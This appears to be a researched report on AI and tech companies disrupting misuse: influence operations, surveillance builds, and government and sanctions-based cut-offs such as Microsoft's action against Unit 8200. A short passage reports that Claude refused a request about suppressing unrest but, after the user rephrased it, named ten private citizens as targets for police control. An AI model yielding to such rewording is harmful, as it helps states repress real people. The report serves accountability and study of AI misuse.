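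Still, the text was easier to replace than the account. OpenAI could cut off the tool that wrote the tweets, but only X could remove the account, which had 600,000 followers, and whoever runs it can get tweets written elsewhere. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, had made a similar point in a 2024 NPR story carried by LAist. He said AI helps propagandists produce more and translate better, but they still struggle to put the result in front of people in a credible way. *Cheap Tricks*, from the outside research firm Graphika, similarly describes AI-enabled operations that mass-produce poor content and get minimal publicly visible engagement.

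OpenAI and Anthropic compare operations using the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. The scale sorts operations into six categories by how far their content has travelled from where the operators first posted it.

| Category | How far the content spread | Example from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The tweets praising a Kenyan minister |
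| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", at the top end |
| Four | Mainstream media | "No Bell", at the low end |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | One of two operations OpenAI exposed in October 2026 |
| Six | A policy response, or a call to violence | None |

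The scale gives investigators a common vocabulary and relies mainly on things outsiders can observe. But it ranks campaigns by the kind of place their content reached, not by how many people saw it or changed their minds because of it. OpenAI put "Trolling Stone", a campaign in defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, at the low end of Category Four. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news sites had published its articles. "Fish Food" stayed in Category Three, even though one of its tweets had 150,000 views, because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet pick up its content.

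A rating also covers the whole operation, so it does not isolate what AI contributed. This matters for the two campaigns with the highest impact so far, which OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*, reports that OpenAI rated them four and five out of six, and calls them the first high-impact campaigns the company has reported.

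The Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", ran a fake research organisation that supposedly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America but mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the organisation recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published seems to have been their own honest work. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

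In the Iranian campaign "Bogus Bylines", operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the pitches, but the campaign succeeded because editors accepted the work. In Anthropic's report, too, the operations with the widest genuine reach were those that Russian state media and radio stations distributed.

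### Users who return and users who move

One man in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved, and expects the people behind the operation to try again.

Exposure doesn't necessarily end an operation. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI had already exposed in October 2024. A year later the group was again using OpenAI's models, this time for content aimed at Africa and Britain. It was also making videos with other companies' AI tools.

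These operations seem to commonly use models from more than one company. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that an operation Anthropic had caught earlier that year was the work of an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published the details. The newest cases may overlap in a similar way. Anthropic linked the radio operation in the Central African Republic to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner group's influence work, and a month later OpenAI found signs that the same organisation was behind "Dark Clark".

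Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that the company has seen people move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. Anthropic has little to gain from saying this, which makes it more credible. His statement isn't enough to determine what share of banned users move or how much worse off they are. Measuring either would take statistical studies of removals rather than individual cases.

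Mali is the clearest example of a ban that came too late. A consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system monitors all three of the country's mobile networks, which have roughly 25 million SIM cards, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. The consultant had Claude remove the prompt for a warrant. Anthropic closed the account, but the intelligence service was running the finished system on its own computers with other models. Anthropic says the ban disrupted the consultant's design work but left the system in operation.

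A ban can achieve more at an earlier stage, and it probably disrupts a customer most while the customer still needs the model to write its software. In June 2026 Anthropic closed an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The account apparently belonged to S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, or to someone working for it. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had yet used the later stages of S2T's product against real targets.

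### How much outsiders can check

Every takedown report combines public material, such as posts and websites, with private material, such as prompts and login records. People outside the company can check only the public material.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reports that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. An Australian professor of food science was listed as the author of a paper on migration.

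Anyone with a search engine can repeat most of that work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers named as affiliates on the institute's website say the affiliation was false. So there is good independent evidence that the institute was misleading people. The claim that Russians were promoting it depends much more on OpenAI's records, although the website's clumsy translations from a Slavic language also support that claim. OpenAI can't explain the role of a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences.

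Other cases have similar outside support. In 2023, journalists at Forbidden Stories described S2T's surveillance product, using leaked documents from the Colombian military. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of how hackers had compromised hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. Anthropic then traced this method to the group it linked to Midnight Blizzard. Hacking cases are generally easier to corroborate because the victims and their security companies have their own evidence.

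The impact sections are weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic often rely on what the operators wrote about themselves. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had a dashboard showing millions of views and likes, but Anthropic warns that it can't verify those numbers. NPR notes that the operators in the October cases claimed one of their stories had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. The companies usually say when they are repeating such claims, but headlines about the reports may omit that caveat.

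According to Martin, security experts have largely praised Anthropic's September report, and he rates it above OpenAI's reports for depth and for the technical indicators that defenders can use. He adds that it gives no overall figures on how much misuse the company detects. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether nine influence operations are most of what Anthropic found or a tiny fraction. The reports also don't show how many bans turned out to be mistakes.

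In 2024 Dark Reading asked OpenAI what exactly it does to "disrupt" an operation and had received no reply when it published. Later reports partly answer the question by describing bans, new detection methods and shared indicators, but they seldom give the date a ban took effect. Articles under the seven invented Iranian bylines appeared from July 2025 until October 2026, the month OpenAI published its findings. Either OpenAI needed over a year to stop the operators or they kept going without ChatGPT, and what the ban achieved depends on which is true.

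One reason to trust the reports is that they include embarrassing details that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. Anthropic admits that Claude refused to write a weekly report for Chinese officials on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In another case, Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard stopping it.

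#### OpenAI's report on critics of data centres

Self-interest is most visible in OpenAI's June 2026 report, which describes two groups of accounts from China. One, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as ordinary Americans and complained that AI data centres were driving up electricity bills. OpenAI had a commercial stake in that debate because it needs data centres to run its models. The other, "Tech and Tariffs", mocked American trade and technology policy. OpenAI was itself a target in that case, in which a set of X accounts claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

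OpenAI calls those claims "entirely false", but it is the only source for that. None of the accounts that made the claims had posted text from OpenAI's models. The company connected the accounts to "Tech and Tariffs" because they reposted its content and accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. X suspended the accounts without relying on OpenAI's assessment. The suspension supports the view that the accounts were fake but doesn't establish that they were Chinese.

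OpenAI's findings are modest. It rated the activity Category One, said most of the posts drew little or no response, and acknowledged that concern about energy prices is genuine. A company that wanted to exaggerate the threat would have claimed more. But OpenAI must catch many operations that nobody notices, and it gave these two their own report. It says they matter because of what they reveal about China's intentions. The findings are also convenient for OpenAI, whose building plans face local opposition, because a hurried reader may conclude that the neighbours' complaints about electricity bills come from Beijing. The posts linked to legitimate news stories about rising prices, and the fact that Chinese operators shared those stories does not make them less accurate.

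### Operations tied to the United States and its allies

The reports also cover operations from countries that aren't America's adversaries. The first influence report, in 2024, included an operation run by an Israeli company whose targets included elections in India. Anthropic's nine influence cases include the Turkish company and the French advertising agency, which changed the political slant of its 70 fake news sites depending on who was paying. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the French operation.

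The campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates, a close American security partner, is the most striking of these because it was attributed to the state itself. One user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and copied the identity of a Swiss organisation to publish human rights reports. The user also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and made sure neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience, and it rated the operation Category Three.

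No influence or surveillance operation in these 2026 reports is tied to the US government. That can't be because American agencies never run them, since Meta said in November 2022 that it had removed a network of fake accounts linked to people associated with the US military. The companies might be reluctant to expose their own government, which regulates them and buys from them. Another possible explanation is that American operators don't need a VPN, so they trigger fewer alerts than people in China, Russia or Iran, who break the rules just by logging in. American agencies may also be working under negotiated exceptions, or with installed copies like Claude Gov, whose prompts the developer never sees.

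## Governments cut off for what they did

Governments that buy a service under their own name rarely lose it for misconduct, as far as is publicly known. The best-documented case is Microsoft's decision to disable services for Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. Comparable cases involve related technologies: phone-unlocking tools in Serbia, spyware in Italy and satellite internet in Ukraine.

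### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

In February 2025, the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to compile information from mass surveillance, including phone calls and text messages that it transcribed and translated. The military then checked this material against its own AI targeting systems, according to a later AP article in SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Internal Microsoft data also linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200.

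That May, Microsoft published the results of a review. It had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an unnamed outside firm. It found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms, or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see the government's cloud contracts with other providers or software running on the military's own machines. Those gaps don't explain why the review missed the recordings, which were on Azure.

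On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli partners described the archive in detail. +972 Magazine's version of their joint investigation, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. Unit 8200 could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. With Azure it began storing the calls of millions, and its staff spoke of "a million calls an hour". The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a segregated area within Azure. Microsoft engineers were then in daily contact with the unit to design it together.

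By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel’s Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* puts the unit's intercepted calls at about 8,000 terabytes, which is consistent with the military's total.

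Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. An officer who had recently served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. These sources are anonymous, and no independent investigator has examined the recordings.

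Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never known about the surveillance. One intelligence source doubted that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were unaware of it. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said, because the unit had told them that its servers were full and that the files were audio.

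The army went further than Microsoft in its denial, saying that the company was not, and never had been, "working with" it to store or process data. Seven weeks later Microsoft announced that it had found evidence that the defence ministry used Azure for storage. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the army meant something very narrow by "working with".

### How Microsoft reached a finding without reading the data

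On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run a second review with help from a technical consultancy. The reviewers worked only from Microsoft's business records, which contained evidence of storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services.

Such records can help test a specific allegation. If a newspaper reports that an army keeps an enormous store of audio in a Dutch data centre and runs AI tools on it, large bills for Dutch storage and AI services make the report more believable. Emails between engineers and officers might also show what the storage was for. Microsoft has not disclosed which records persuaded it.

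Microsoft said publicly that it had evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. It seems to have been blunter in private. Sources cited in the Guardian article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* (2025) said Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service.

Microsoft acted before the review was complete. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services within the terms. The company does not report whether the ministry took that chance. This moved part of the burden of proof to the customer. A provider that refuses to open a customer's files probably has few other ways to enforce rules about their contents.

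Business records also existed in May, so the promise of privacy can't fully explain why the first review found nothing. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research organisation, argues in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the interviews were at fault, because the best-informed employees had told the reviewers the least.

*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft worried that some staff in Israel had not been fully transparent with headquarters. The inquiry also examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the army after the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023. Several of the employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

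The May review may also have focused on the wrong thing. Microsoft's statement dealt mainly with whether its technology had been used to target or harm people, and a reviewer who didn't know the purpose of a large archive of recordings might not have seen it as harmful. But the Associated Press had described mass surveillance on Azure three months earlier, so Microsoft had reason to look for surveillance.

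### What Microsoft disabled and what the ministry kept

The ministry lost some cloud storage and AI services but kept its other Microsoft services, and the company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft would not confirm to the Associated Press that the unit concerned was Unit 8200. It also would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the same work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

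Employee activists in the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid had demanded that Microsoft go further and end its contracts with the defence ministry. A Microsoft engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May, and in August protesters occupied Smith's office. Hossam Nasr, one of the group's organisers, called the September decision an "unprecedented win" but objected that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit."

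Some investors made a more modest demand. According to *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a shareholder briefing, 59 investors with more than $80 million in Microsoft shares filed a proposal on 1 July 2025 asking the company to report on whether its human rights checks could detect customers' misuse of its technology. Months of protest had not led to a cut-off before the Guardian's article appeared, but they may have made Microsoft more willing to act on it.

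The effect on Unit 8200 was probably small, since the unit had apparently moved the recordings within days of the article, weeks before the cut-off. An anonymous Israeli official claimed that the army's capabilities did not suffer, and the early move makes that more plausible. Neither Amazon nor the army answered the Guardian's request for comment on the reported plan to use Amazon's cloud.

It is less clear whether the unit needed a cloud company at all. The investigation's sources said Sariel had approached Microsoft because military servers could not hold so much material. Another source said buying servers would have cost significantly less than moving the data to Azure. If so, the unit could rebuild the archive on its own machines, though it would need time to buy and install them.

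The early removal also led to a legal complaint. In December 2025 the campaign group Eko asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Microsoft in the European Union, to investigate. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the complaint cites Microsoft employees who allege that the company helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. In The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that Microsoft opened its inquiry only once the data was beyond the reach of European regulators.

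Microsoft answered that its customers own their data and that the ministry had chosen to move it. The dates fit the council's account, since the article appeared on 6 August and the inquiry opened on 15 August. They fit Microsoft's account equally well, because the article's exposure of the secret archive would have given the intelligence unit its own reason to move the data. The regulator confirmed that it was assessing the complaint, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft slapped with EU complaint over alleged storage of Israeli surveillance data*.

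### How the inquiry ended

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Covington had finished its work after the September announcement without changing its factual findings. The inquiry therefore never established what the military had stored or how it had used the material, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out.

Microsoft promised to examine national security contracts more closely before signing them, and to review how customers use its services when political circumstances or a project's scope change. It also set up a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. A further measure covers staff with security clearances from foreign governments. It could matter more than its wording suggests, because an employee cleared to work on a secret Israeli project may not be free to tell headquarters about it. These measures mostly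 make Microsoft more likely to hear from people who already know what customers store, and none lets it see that data itself.

Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary faced larger consequences. Its head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after a team from headquarters investigated its work with the defence ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft placed the subsidiary under its French branch. Globes reports that the investigators examined other military units and found patterns of use that Microsoft considers violations. Microsoft declined to comment on the report, and its June summary does not mention the departures.

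The cut-off may have hurt Microsoft's business more than Unit 8200's capability. Globes reports that defence computing units have moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. Both sides reportedly want to renew the ministry's contract at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* presents the affair as evidence that relying on foreign cloud companies has harmed Israel.

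It is difficult to tell how much business Microsoft lost because of the cut-off. Under Project Nimbus, the Israeli government was encouraging public bodies to switch to Amazon and Google long before the dispute. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reports that finance ministry departments also decided to replace Microsoft's Office programs with Google's. The defence ministry might have moved much of its work anyway, though the cut-off gave it a reason to hurry.

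### Cellebrite and Serbia

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells tools that let police unlock phones and copy their contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and the country's security agency, the BIA, had used these tools against journalists and activists. One journalist, Slaviša Milanov, had to leave his phone at a police station after a traffic stop. Amnesty's technical staff later found traces of Cellebrite's tool on it, along with spyware called NoviSpy. The tool had unlocked the phone so that someone could install the spyware, which Cellebrite had not made.

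The Serbian police called the report "absolutely incorrect", and the BIA also rejected it. After investigating, Cellebrite announced in February 2025 that it had stopped "the relevant customers" in Serbia from using its products. It did not name them or publish its evidence. Its decision still contradicts the police account, since a company has little reason to give up a paying customer over allegations it believes are false.

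Three days after Cellebrite's announcement, Amnesty reported that Serbian authorities had also used a Cellebrite tool on a student protester's phone on 25 December 2024. This was nine days after Amnesty's first report, so exposure alone had evidently not stopped them.

It is unknown how much the cut-off hindered them. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that unlocking tools exploit, so a tool that gets no updates should gradually fail on newer phones. But the police could buy a rival product, and the cut-off did not disable NoviSpy on phones that already had it.

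### Paragon and Italy

Paragon, a company founded in Israel, sells governments Graphite, spyware that can read the messages on a phone. On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp announced that it had warned about 90 users, including journalists, that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of a charity that rescues migrants at sea. Within a week, the Guardian and Haaretz reported that Paragon had ended its relationship with Italy because its terms forbid the targeting of journalists and civil society.

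The Italian government disputed this. A minister told parliament the following week that the contract was still in force. Soon afterwards, the government said the two sides had suspended the spyware's use while parliament's intelligence oversight committee, COPASIR, investigated. The committee reported in June that Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies had both used Graphite. It considered the surveillance of Casarini lawful and found no evidence that the agencies had targeted Cancellato.

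The committee described the end of the contracts as a mutual decision, but Paragon said it had ended them itself after Italy declined its offer to help determine whether anyone had used the system against Cancellato. Italy's intelligence department confirmed that it had declined the offer, because it would not expose secret records to a foreign company.

Paragon needed Italy's cooperation because Graphite logs each use on the customer's server, where Paragon can't read the log. Anthropic has the same problem with Claude Gov, because only the Pentagon can see its risk scores. A log like this helps an official investigator with legal powers, such as COPASIR, but is of little use to the provider.

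Later in June, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed traces of Graphite on the phone of Ciro Pellegrino, another Fanpage journalist, but could not identify the government responsible. Italy's agencies lost access to the spyware, but no public evidence shows whether they had to abandon an investigation or bought a replacement.

### Starlink and Ukraine

SpaceX began supplying Starlink, its satellite internet service, to Ukraine soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukraine's army came to depend on it. SpaceX objected to Starlink being used in attacks on the invading forces, though in this case nobody accused the customer of abusing civilians.

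In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet near Crimea with naval drones guided through Starlink. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk said he refused because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war.

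In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious intervention. Three people familiar with the matter said Musk had ordered an engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukrainian troops and drones lost communications, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate without specifying what was wrong.

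SpaceX has confirmed other limits. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said Starlink was never meant to be a weapon and the company had taken steps to restrict its use for controlling drones. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, responded that companies had to decide whether they were on the side of Ukraine's right to freedom. Ukraine kept using Starlink widely, which suggests it had no adequate substitute.

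### Who noticed the problem

| Case | What prompted the provider to act | Who investigated | What the state lost | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Israel | Outside: journalists with inside sources | A law firm Microsoft hired | Some cloud storage and AI services | Little, according to an Israeli official |
| Cellebrite and Serbia | Outside: Amnesty International | Amnesty, then Cellebrite | Phone-unlocking tools for certain agencies | Unknown |
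| Paragon and Italy | Outside: WhatsApp's warnings to its users | COPASIR and Citizen Lab | Graphite | Unknown |
| Starlink and Ukraine | Inside: SpaceX's leadership | No known formal inquiry | Coverage in some areas, some drone use | A stalled attack, if Reuters is right |

No provider in these cases announced that its own monitoring had caught a government breaking the rules. Starlink comes closest, but no compliance team had found a breach, and the reported orders came from Musk and reflected his fear of escalation.

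This is a poor record for the companies' own checks. In a shareholder proposal to Microsoft, IPJC (2026) stresses that the Guardian, not the company's human rights checks, identified the misuse. Microsoft's position on monitoring has barely changed since. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. According to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, a Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons".

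There is a good case for that restraint, because a cloud company that searched its customers' files for misconduct would also be reading the files of hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties. But it means that enforcement of Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance depends on leaks. An army could break the same rule for years if its officers never talked to journalists, and a police force can avoid exposure if its targets never send their phones to a forensic laboratory. SpaceX, by contrast, can enforce a territorial limit on Starlink without anyone's help, because it has to know roughly where a terminal is to serve it.

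The record may also make companies look worse at noticing breaches than they are. These cases became famous largely because journalists and campaigners started them. If a provider found a breach itself and settled it privately with the ministry, neither side would have much reason to tell anyone. Silence from other companies is also hard to interpret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, asked Google and Amazon how they were meeting their human rights commitments, and says neither gave a substantive answer. They may have investigated their Israeli customers and found nothing, or they may not have investigated at all.

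Four cases can't show how often providers catch misuse or how often they act on it. They do show that a provider can cut off part of a state's service while keeping the state as a customer, and that it can gather enough evidence to act without opening any files. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a cut-off, because most of what is known comes from companies and officials defending their own conduct. Still, the two military cases suggest that the effects may depend on whether the customer has warning and an alternative ready. Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the Guardian's article and the cut-off, and seems to have needed only a few days. The Ukrainian troops near Beryslav, according to Reuters, had no warning and no other network ready.

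## Customers cut off for who they are

Microsoft announced its action against Unit 8200 seven weeks after the Guardian's article. Providers can act much faster when they cut off customers for who they are, because they need no evidence of what those customers did. Some of these cut-offs follow sanctions or other laws, while others are the AI companies' own choice.

### Cut-offs that followed sanctions

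American cloud companies left Russia in stages. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft suspended new sales there, and Amazon and Google stopped taking new Russian cloud customers. Many existing customers kept their service for another two years. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of business management and industrial design software to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. Microsoft then told Russian organisations that they would lose many of its cloud products in March 2024. The US Treasury's own ban took effect in September 2024, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites it as an example of sanctions that cover cloud services.

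These bans covered Russian customers regardless of their conduct, from a furniture maker's accounting system to an arms factory's design tools, though the American ban exempted firms in Russia that Americans owned or controlled. The bans took effect slowly, which gave Russian customers two years' warning to find replacements.

#### Nayara Energy

Sanctions can affect a company in a country that has not imposed them. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner that Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) describes as majority-owned by Russian interests. Within days Microsoft had stopped serving Nayara, which, according to S&P Global, has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and 7 percent of its fuel stations.

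Nayara's staff lost Outlook email and Teams when Microsoft suspended its services. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports the company's complaint that it could not reach its own data despite having paid for its licences in full. Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, for email and sued Microsoft. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports Nayara's argument that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension.

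The Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Two days later, Microsoft had restored the services and Nayara withdrew its petition. According to Yadav's *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (2025), the judge saw no reason to keep the case open once the services were back, and he left Nayara free to return if it had similar trouble again. Nayara nonetheless announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) repeated the claim. No court decided whether the EU's sanctions obliged Microsoft to cut Nayara off or whether Indian law forbade it.

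Microsoft restored Nayara's service while the sanctions were still in force, so it presumably thought they left it a choice. In Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025), Microsoft says it was talking to the EU about continuing service. Nayara called the original decision a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. That seems fair, although a company that risks penalties in Europe has good reason to read sanctions broadly and check the details afterwards. Nayara also had other problems. Its refinery had cut output because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

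#### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court's judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and his former defence minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email. JusticeInfo reports that Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

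Microsoft's Brad Smith replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Techzine reports that Microsoft was in contact with the court when Khan's account was disconnected. Smith's statement and the Associated Press report can both be true, because the court was Microsoft's customer and Khan was one of its users, but they differ on who made the decision. Microsoft later asked the British Parliament to correct evidence it had given about the episode. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft's position is that the court decides which users have access. If the court did disconnect Khan, it did so knowing that American sanctions might prevent Microsoft from serving him.

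The United States imposed sanctions on four of the court's judges that June. Microsoft told the New York Times that it had not suspended their accounts and had changed its policies in the meantime. The judges faced much the same sanctions as Khan, so the law probably did not require Microsoft to go as far as it did in his case. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Other European institutions have made similar plans.

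### Exclusions that AI companies chose

OpenAI never offered its services in China, but many Chinese developers used its API anyway. In June 2024 it emailed users there to say that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, quickly offered displaced customers free credits and help moving to their own models. Microsoft, whose cloud also carried OpenAI's models, said that nothing had changed for its customers in China. A Chinese company that qualified for Microsoft's service could therefore keep using models that OpenAI would not sell it directly.

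Anthropic's September 2025 rule applies to companies based on who owns them rather than where they are located. It could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

#### How the ownership test works

The rule's 50 percent threshold counts stakes held "directly or indirectly". Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which in turn owns 60 percent of a robot maker in Munich. One way to measure indirect ownership is to multiply the stakes. By that measure, the Shanghai company owns 36 percent of the robot maker, which is below the threshold, so the robot maker is allowed to use Claude.

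The alternative is to trace control down the chain. The Shanghai company owns a majority of the Singapore holding company, so it can decide how that company votes its majority stake in the Munich robot maker. Under this method, the robot maker counts as Chinese-owned and loses access. The US Treasury uses a version of this method for sanctions. Anthropic does not choose between the methods in its announcement, but its stated worry that a parent company could be forced to give orders fits this one better.

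| Who owns the Munich company | Multiplying the stakes | Following control |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore company holds 51%; a Shanghai company owns all of the Singapore company | 51%, barred | Barred |
| A Singapore company holds 60%; a Shanghai company owns 60% of the Singapore company | 36%, allowed | Barred |
| A Singapore company holds 80% and a Shanghai company 20%; the Shanghai company also owns 45% of the Singapore company | 36% + 20% = 56%, barred | Only the direct 20% counts, allowed |
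| A Shanghai company holds 30% and an unrelated Shenzhen company 25% | 55%, barred if Anthropic adds separate owners together | Barred on the same condition |

Anthropic bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region. Majority ownership meets that test, but a 45 percent stake could also be enough if the shareholder appoints most of the board. Nayara would be a hard case. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it, and Russian ownership passes half only when one adds the share of UCP, a Russian investment fund in the consortium that owns most of the rest. An ordinary sign-up form would show none of this, and a share sale could quickly change whether a company is barred.

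### Chinese labs and copied outputs

In its most detailed account of enforcement against Chinese companies, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three labs of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or roughly 1 percent.

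Anthropic attributes all three campaigns with high confidence. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Hundreds of accounts sent near-identical requests aimed at the same narrow skill. This is better evidence than the switch, which alone would prove little because ordinary customers also like new models.

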